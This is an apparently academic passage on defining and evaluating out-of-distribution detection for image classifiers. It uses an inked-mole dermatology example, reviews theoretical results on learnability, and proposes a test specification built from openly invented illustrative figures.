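A density of zero stays zero under every invertible change of scale. This suggests defining an image as OOD if the training source could never produce it, since that definition doesn't depend on how the image is represented. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue for this view of common test sets. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, often assign higher densities to photographs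 of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models. They argue that even an infinite sample from the CIFAR-10 source would contain no house numbers, so a perfect model would give them a density of zero.

A small error can make a generative model assign higher probabilities to foreign images than to genuine ones. Suppose the source produces a million images with equal probability, and there are 10,000 foreign images that it never produces. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the foreign images, each of them gets 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001, while each genuine image gets 0.00000099. Every foreign image is then more probable under the model than any genuine one, although 99% of the images it generates are genuine.

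Zhang and colleagues also show that if the training source and the reject group can produce the same images, no detector can be right every time, and a wrong model may do better than a perfect one. In one experiment, they used a trained network as the true source of images and a second, partly trained network as an imperfect copy. The copy separated the source's images from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the source network itself.

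Under covariate shift, overlap between the original and shifted distributions is hard to avoid. Suppose the sharpness of ordinary photographs is normally distributed and a dirty lens lowers it by one standard deviation. Many photographs taken through the dirty lens would still be sharper than many ordinary ones, so a detector that uses only sharpness could reach an AUROC of at most 76%. Le Lan and Dinh add that even slight Gaussian noise gives every image a density above zero, so no image can be ruled out as impossible. Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption of no overlap is untestable.

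The definition therefore works better for an image of a house number sent to an animal classifier than for a gradual shift such as blur. It also doesn't specify what counts as the "source". For example, ink is impossible in Anthony and colleagues' filtered training data but possible in the collection they started from.

### No detector works against every shift

Zhang and colleagues prove that any score computed from a single image does no better than guessing on at least one possible OOD distribution, as long as different images can share a score. The proof by Jaziri and colleagues uses a similar idea. For example, suppose the old source produces images with two independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. A new source flips the sign of the second feature whenever the two signs differ, so the two signs always match. The flip doesn't change an image's distance from the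 centre, so its density under the old distribution stays the same and a density detector can't detect the change. The shift is visible only across a collection of images, and the old source could have produced every one of them, so it isn't clear that a clinic should reject any of them.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and again in an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), study what a detector can learn from in-distribution data alone. They call a training distribution together with an OOD distribution a "domain". Detection is learnable over a set of domains if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best performance its class of models allows, in every domain of the set, as the training data grow. The answer depends on the set:

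- If the set contains every possible domain, detection isn't learnable for any class of models that can divide inputs into accepted and rejected ones in more than one way.
- If the training and OOD distributions never overlap, detection is still not learnable when the class can reject any given input, has no finite limit on how many inputs it can accept, and has a finite VC dimension (a measure of flexibility).
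- If there are finitely many possible training distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each training distribution has a model that is close to optimal both on its own data and against every OOD distribution paired with it.

Neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, detection when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible colour images of just 32 × 32 pixels. Even in the simplest case, with one known class, the set of models must then contain almost every way of dividing those images into accepted and rejected ones.

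Fang and colleagues study new classes, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ignore class labels, so their results also apply to inked photographs of moles. They prove that a lack of overlap between ordinary and OOD images isn't enough to make detection learnable, even with no fixed limit on the amount of training data, but that extra assumptions can make it learnable. For example, suppose every OOD image is more than a known distance τ from every image the training source can produce. The detector can then accept every image within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD image, and it wrongly rejects fewer ordinary images as the training set grows.

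This assumption fails for a mole that is gradually covered in ink. The last accepted photograph and the first rejected one are nearly identical wherever a labelling rule puts the boundary, so there is no gap of size τ. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection without a gap is still learnable if the groups don't overlap and the density of one of them is smooth enough, because few images from that group then lie close to the boundary. In either case, the engineer has to assume something about images that the training data don't contain.

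These theorems limit how well OOD inputs can be detected, but they don't limit how OOD can be defined, because each domain specifies its OOD distribution in advance. A property can be well defined even if no method can always detect it. For example, whether a computer program will ever stop is a precise question, but no general procedure answers it for every program. The theorems do rule out a universal detector, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one.

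### One line of ink and two tasks

Suppose a clinic's software uses each photograph for two tasks. It diagnoses the mole, and it records whether the mole is on the scalp or the back. To keep the example simple, suppose that only the mole's border matters for the diagnosis, only the surrounding skin matters for the location, and half of the moles are malignant. A line of ink then hides the whole border. With invented figures, the best possible accuracies are:

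| Task | Clean photograph | Inked photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant or benign | 90% | 50% |
| Scalp or back | 95% | 95% |

If a rejection is one-fifth as bad as a mistake, the software should reject the inked photograph for diagnosis but accept it for recording the location. Both tasks use the same photograph and can use the same training photographs. A rule based only on these images must therefore give the same verdict for both tasks, and that verdict will be wrong for one of them.

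Hong and colleagues make the same point about backgrounds. A familiar object in front of a new background should be OOD for a classifier that recognizes scenes, but not for one that names objects.

This argument is stronger than the others because it would hold even with a perfect detector and unlimited data. It proves that a definition must refer to the task. Long and colleagues' semantic space does so because it depends on the training labels. The argument still allows a single definition for every application, provided that the definition takes the task as an input.

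### A boundary nobody can compute

Anthony and colleagues go further. They write that an absolute boundary can't be defined in advance because it would "presuppose a perfect OOD detector". But defining a boundary is different from knowing which side of it an image is on. Let

e(x) = 1 − max_y p(y|x)

be the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve on images identical to x. For a tolerance t, the images with e(x) > t form a well-defined group, even if nobody can calculate e(x) for a real photograph.

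The earlier toy example, in which an "image" is a single number with added noise, has such a boundary. With noise of s = 2 and a tolerance of 20%, the system should reject every x between −2.95 and 2.95. A detector built on the wrong assumption that s = 0 rejects only values between −0.17 and 0.17. The correct boundary is well defined even though this detector gets it wrong, and the detector's error is measured against it.

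Testing a detector is difficult in practice because every photograph needs an "accept" or "reject" label. But the people who assign the labels can use information that the detector lacks, such as a biopsy showing whether a mole is malignant. Researchers could also measure how often dermatologists misdiagnose moles at each amount of ink. If the true error rate at one level is 20%, testing 200 moles gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Such estimates locate the boundary for groups of similar photographs, but not for each photograph.

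The boundary still isn't absolute, because p(y|x) depends on the patients as well as the image. If doctors at one hospital mark only suspicious moles in ink and 90% of those are malignant, answering "malignant" for every covered mole gives an error rate of 10%. With a tolerance of 20%, the system should then accept photographs in which nobody can see the mole. To avoid this, the definition has to state which patients it covers and whether the ink itself counts as evidence. It is therefore reasonable for Anthony and colleagues to define OOD operationally, but the perfect-detector argument doesn't support that choice.

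### When the training data are unknown

Ink on a skin photograph can't serve as an unfamiliar input for a large pretrained model that may have seen ink in training. Anthony and colleagues therefore left models such as CLIP out of their comparison, since the models' huge training sets probably include the same public skin photographs or others with similar artefacts.

If a developer keeps the training data secret, a clinic can't check whether they include inked photographs. Even with full access, someone would have to decide how many inked photographs among billions of images make ink "in-distribution". A model may also fail on an artefact it has seen in training, and Anthony and colleagues cite evidence that such models become less accurate under distribution shift.

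A model may also have two training distributions. Suppose a clinic takes a pretrained network and trains it further on clean photographs of moles. Ink markings are absent from the clinic's data but may be common in the developer's pretraining data. The phrase "differs from the training distribution" is therefore ambiguous unless the definition specifies which distribution it means.

A clinic that doesn't know what data a model was trained on can use a reference it does know. For example, the test for harmful shift by Podkopaev and Ramdas uses labelled validation images and needs no access to the training data. Unknown training data are therefore a problem for definitions based on the training distribution, but not for those based on measured performance. The validation images have to be new to the model, however. If the model was trained on them, the measured error could be too low, and the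 test might raise an alarm about a new camera that does no harm.

### A general definition with application-specific parameters

Yang and colleagues make the best case for a general definition. They say that "distribution" in OOD detection must be defined for each application, and suggest that a detector should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For most image classifiers, these are images of new classes, while for a game-playing agent that isn't meant to work outside its training environment, they are inputs from any other environment. Yang and colleagues would also allow this stricter definition in high-risk medical and privacy-sensitive applications.

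Whether a classifier "cannot" handle an image is a question of fact, but the people who run the system must decide what it "does not want" to handle. "Cannot" could itself mean that the classifier gets this particular image wrong, that its error rate on such images is too high, or that nobody could do better.

One can still write all these rules in the same form: reject x if r(x) > t.

| Rule | What r measures | What has to be specified |
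|---|---|---|
| Reject new classes | Whether the class is new | The known classes |
| Reject changes of appearance | Distance from the reference images | The reference images and the scale |
| Reject likely mistakes | The chance that the classifier is wrong | The classifier and the patients |
| Reject unreadable images | The lowest achievable error | The task, the patients and the permitted evidence |

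The form is general because it leaves r unspecified. Until someone chooses r, it doesn't determine how to treat the image of a mole with a dot at the edge of the frame.

A more informative general definition would define r as an expected loss, so that the system rejects an image when the expected loss from answering is higher than that of the best alternative. This is Chow's rule, adjusted as in eye screening for unequal errors and for options such as a second photograph. Under this definition, the system can't reject the mole with the dot merely because the training photographs had no ink. The definition still allows Yang and colleagues' strict medical policy, because if mistakes are grave and nobody has measured the classifier's accuracy on inked photographs, the expected loss from answering may be too high for all of them. Every application can use this definition, but the images rejected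 will depend on the task, the patients and the losses.

Li and colleagues claim that detectors answer "the wrong questions" and should instead determine whether an image came from the training distribution. Whether this criticism holds also depends on the application. It is decisive for a curator who wants to keep images from other sources out of a collection. But a clinic needs to know whether a diagnosis is reliable, and even a perfect test of whether the image came from the training distribution wouldn't establish that. Maximum probability at least estimates the diagnosis's reliability, although it can be badly wrong when the classifier is overconfident.

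## How to specify a covariate out-of-distribution test

Suppose a clinic tests its lesion classifier on 200 moles, half of them malignant. Software covers part of each mole with opaque ink at five levels of severity, so there are 200 photographs per level and 1,000 in all. The clinic runs one classifier and one detector, with a fixed threshold, on all of them. With invented figures, it gets these counts:

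| Level | Flagged | Misclassified | Misclassified and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 140 | 90 | 70 |
| 5 | 190 | 100 | 96 |
| Total | 416 | 270 | 203 |

The detector flagged 416 photographs. Whether that is a good result depends on which photographs it should have flagged:

| Labelling rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
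| All shifted images are ID | undefined | 416/1,000 = 41.6% |
| All shifted images are OOD | 416/1,000 = 41.6% | undefined without clean images |
| Levels 4 and 5 are OOD, because experts judge them unusable | 330/400 = 82.5% | 86/600 = 14.3% |
| Misclassified images are OOD | 203/270 = 75.2% | 213/730 = 29.2% |

The same 41.6% is a false-alarm rate under one of the first two rules and a detection rate under the other, so readers need to know the rule to tell whether a lower figure would be better. The last two rules give different labels to many photographs. At levels 4 and 5, the detector flagged 164 photographs that the classifier got right. These count as detections under the rule based on expert judgment and as false alarms under the rule based on the classifier's mistakes.

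### Farquhar and Gal's four types

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that researchers may mistake progress in limited cases for general progress on OOD data. They criticize the standard definition, under which any difference in distribution makes data OOD, and instead distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They sort existing datasets, evaluations and techniques into these types and provide a template for researchers to state the scope of the shift they studied.

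Judging by the names, inked copies of clean photographs and the corrupted images in ImageNet-C seem to be transformed data. Photographs from a second hospital would be related data, and photographs of burns sent to a lesion classifier would belong to the complement. Synthetic data seems to mean artificially produced inputs, although a generated picture of a bison in snow could plausibly count as transformed too.

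Naming the type prevents a team that tested only inked copies from claiming success on burns, but it doesn't settle which inked copies the detector should reject. All 1,000 photographs in the clinic's test are of the same type, yet the four labelling rules give four different results. A covariate test must therefore also specify the task, the remaining evidence and the consequences of errors.

### Stating an operating domain in advance

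Safety engineers already write specifications of this kind. Before they build a system, they define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. Hogde and colleagues describe this domain as a combined description of the environment and the system, including bounds such as levels of rain or a maximum wind speed. The engineers then write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in that domain. This argument may not hold outside the domain.

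Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign because few training images show it. The model may also have failed to learn another European sign because the developers chose training settings that maximized its overall score. All three signs can cause trouble on the road, but the developers only have to fix how the model handles the last two, by collecting more data or training the model differently.

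The main advantage of an operating domain is that it commits the developers before they see any results. If the clinic declares in advance that its classifier must cope with ink at levels 1 to 3, the developers can't later dismiss the 50 mistakes at level 3 as out of scope. Engineers sometimes narrow the domain when they find a weakly covered region, according to Hodge and colleagues. This is reasonable if the clinic can keep photographs from the excluded region away from the classifier, for instance by wiping off the ink. But dropping levels 4 and 5 also cuts the classifier's error rate from 27% to 13.3% without any change to the model.

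An operating domain can also omit the condition that causes trouble. Hodge and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what developers intend a system to do and what they manage to write down. A domain that covers cameras, lighting and skin types may not include ink. People also deliberately use systems outside their domain, as when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain.

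The boundary of the domain also does not separate safe inputs from unsafe ones, and Hodge and colleagues complain that some researchers confuse the two distinctions. A system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely, and it can make a dangerous mistake on an input well inside its domain. A limit on rainfall does not determine how clear the image is, since the same rain may blur one sign and leave another readable. A test specification therefore also needs evidence about the images themselves.

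### Task, reference data and factor

The first entry states the model's task and which data count as familiar. "Skin photographs" is too vague, because a whole public collection may include many photographs with ink, while a filtered copy has none. The entry should also give the source of the test images. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that researchers generally produce label-preserving shifts by transforming training images. A classifier trained on a particular mole may recognize it under the ink, which would make its accuracy look too good. The clinic should therefore add ink only to photographs of moles that it kept out of training.

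The specification should describe the factor, which is whatever the researchers changed, in specific terms such as "opaque black ink over the mole" instead of "covariate shift". Jaziri and colleagues point out that risks and remedies differ even between shifts of the same type. A nurse can wipe ink off the skin, but preventing blur takes a steadier camera. If a generator produced the images, the specification should include the generator and the prompts. Long and colleagues, for example, made their prompts by combining the official style templates of Stable Diffusion XL with class names from ImageNet-21K.

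The choice of factor can also determine which detector performs best. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared methods on 14 pairs of English datasets. The two main approaches, one based on a classifier's confidence and the other on the probability of the text, responded differently to changes in background and changes in meaning. The paper calls for researchers to define OOD explicitly whenever they compare detectors.

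### Severity and remaining evidence

The severity entry gives the scale, its levels and its range. Suppose the five levels in the clinic's test cover 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the mole's area. Most summary figures depend on the range. If the clinic had stopped at level 3 and labelled misclassified images as OOD, the detection rate would have been 46.3% (37/80) instead of 75.2%, and the false-alarm rate 9.4% instead of 29.2%.

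The area covered by ink doesn't show whether a diagnosis is still possible, so the next entry records who checked this and how. Suppose five dermatologists diagnose the inked photographs. If one of them saw the same mole at level 1 and again at level 5, they could diagnose the second photograph from memory. The clinic can avoid this by showing each dermatologist all 200 moles once, 40 at each level, and rotating the levels so that every photograph gets exactly one reading and each level gets 200. The clinic can call a level unusable if the dermatologists' accuracy at that level, checked against biopsies, falls below 80%.

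Hu and colleagues write such limits as requirements that software can check. In one example, the share of labels that the system preserves under frost should not decrease as long as the visual change is at most 0.91. This requirement tests whether the system keeps the same answer, right or wrong, so its limit may differ from the limit for correct answers. The form is worth copying because it states the task, the type of change, the range and the condition for passing.

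### Labels, models and borderline images

The labelling rule has to be precise enough for another team to apply it to a new photograph without running the detector. Using an OOD score to assign the labels would make the detector right by definition and hide the flaw that Li and colleagues see in such scores.

If the labels depend on the classifier, the specification must identify its exact version, since retraining can move photographs from one group to the other. When the labels don't depend on the classifier, a detector can score perfectly and still miss many of the classifier's mistakes. For example, a second detector that flags every photograph at levels 4 and 5 and no others would have a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms under the experts' rule. But it would catch only 190 of the classifier's 270 mistakes (70.4%), while the first detector catches 75.2% at almost the same false-alarm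 rate.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) found in experiments on popular datasets that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors in the OOD setting didn't identify the one that was best at catching errors. The paper proposes testing for inputs outside the model's scope instead, meaning those the model gets wrong. A study can report both OOD detection and error detection results, as long as it doesn't present one as the other.

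Borderline images also need a rule before the test begins. Suppose the dermatologists' accuracy at level 3 is so close to 80% that the clinic can't classify the level with confidence. It has three options:

| Treatment of level 3 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 82.5% | 14.3% |
| Reject | 65.0% | 6.5% |
| Leave out | 82.5% | 6.5% |

Leaving the level out gives the better detection rate and the better false-alarm rate, even though the detector is the same and the clinic will still receive such photographs. Researchers may have good reasons to exclude images that nobody can label, but they should then report how many they excluded and the results under both other treatments.

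### Costs and threshold

A threshold is part of the test, so the specification should state which data the researchers used to set it. The clinic could choose the value at which the detector rejects 5% of a separate set of clean photographs. If it instead tried several thresholds on the inked photographs and kept the best, the results would overstate how well the detector would perform on the next batch.

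The costs determine whether that threshold is any good. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection 0.2. The detector lets 270 − 203 = 67 mistakes through and rejects 416 photographs, so the total cost is

67 + 0.2 × 416 = 150.2.

Answering everything would give a total penalty of 270, and rejecting everything would give 200. The second detector, which rejects only levels 4 and 5, would let 80 mistakes through and give a total of 160. Calculating these totals requires the true diagnoses but no OOD labels, so two teams that disagree about what "OOD" means can still agree on them.

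They do have to agree on the penalty for a rejection, relative to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The first detector is better than answering everything if the rejection penalty is below 203/416 ≈ 0.49, and better than rejecting everything if it is above 67/584 ≈ 0.11. A clinic that considers a missed melanoma worse than a needless biopsy would also have to give those two mistakes different penalties.

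### Results by severity

The clinic's totals conceal a large difference between the levels:

| Level | Rejected, of those misclassified | Rejected, of those classified correctly | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | 78% | 64% | 33% |
| 5 | 96% | 94% | 40% |

The detector separates mistakes from correct answers best at level 3. At level 5 it rejects both at nearly the same rate, as expected when the mole is invisible and the classifier is guessing. Much of the gap between the overall rates of 75.2% and 29.2% therefore comes from the detector's response to the amount of ink. Within a single level, the detector is often much worse at separating mistakes from correct answers.

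The totals also depend on the test using equal numbers of photographs at each level, a mix that a real clinic is unlikely to receive. Suppose 60% of a clinic's inked photographs are at level 1, 20% at level 2, 10% at level 3, and 5% at each of the last two. If the rates within each level stayed the same, the detector would catch about 55% of the classifier's mistakes, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Under the experts' rule, the detection rate would stay at 82.5% and the false-alarm rate would fall to 8.4%. Readers can repeat this calculation for another clinic only if the researchers publish the counts for each level.

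### The completed specification

For the ink test, the nine entries could read as follows:

| Entry | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task and reference data | Malignant or benign, confirmed by biopsy; training photographs without ink; 200 test moles kept out of training, half of them malignant |
| Factor varied | Opaque black ink, drawn by software over the mole; no new classes |
| Severity scale and range | 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the mole's area; 200 photographs per level |
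| Evidence that the task remains answerable | Five dermatologists, one reading per photograph; at least 80% accuracy at levels 1 to 3, less at levels 4 and 5 |
| Labelling rule | Main result: accept levels 1 to 3, reject levels 4 and 5. Second result: reject misclassified photographs |
| Dependence on a model | None for the main labels; the second set applies only to the tested version of the classifier |
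| Borderline inputs | No exclusions; if a level's status is uncertain, results with it in each group |
| Costs and threshold | Wrong answer 1, rejection 0.2; threshold set to reject 5% of separate clean photographs |
| Results by severity | Counts of flagged, misclassified, and both, at every level; main result 82.5% detection and 14.3% false alarms; second result 75.2% and 29.2% |

With this specification, readers can directly compare all the figures from two papers that test different detectors on the same photographs and classifier. If the classifiers also differ, the detection and false-alarm rates under the experts' rule remain comparable because the labels stay the same. The rates for catching mistakes are no longer comparable, but readers can still compare the two systems' total costs.

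Results from a paper that applies the same specification to different moles can still be compared level by level, but less precisely. With 200 independent moles in each study, two detection rates of around 70% at level 4 could differ by about nine percentage points by chance. Combining the five levels doesn't provide 1,000 independent cases, because the same 200 moles appear at each level.

If another paper varies blur, readers can't match its blur levels to the ink test's levels. At most, they could compare the detectors at the blur and ink levels where dermatologists reach the same accuracy, such as 80%.

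A different labelling rule is the easiest obstacle to overcome. If a paper reports the three counts for each level, readers can calculate the results under all four rules, as in the table at the start of this section. If it reports only "41.6%", they can't convert it to either of the last two rules, even if they know which of the first two the researchers used.
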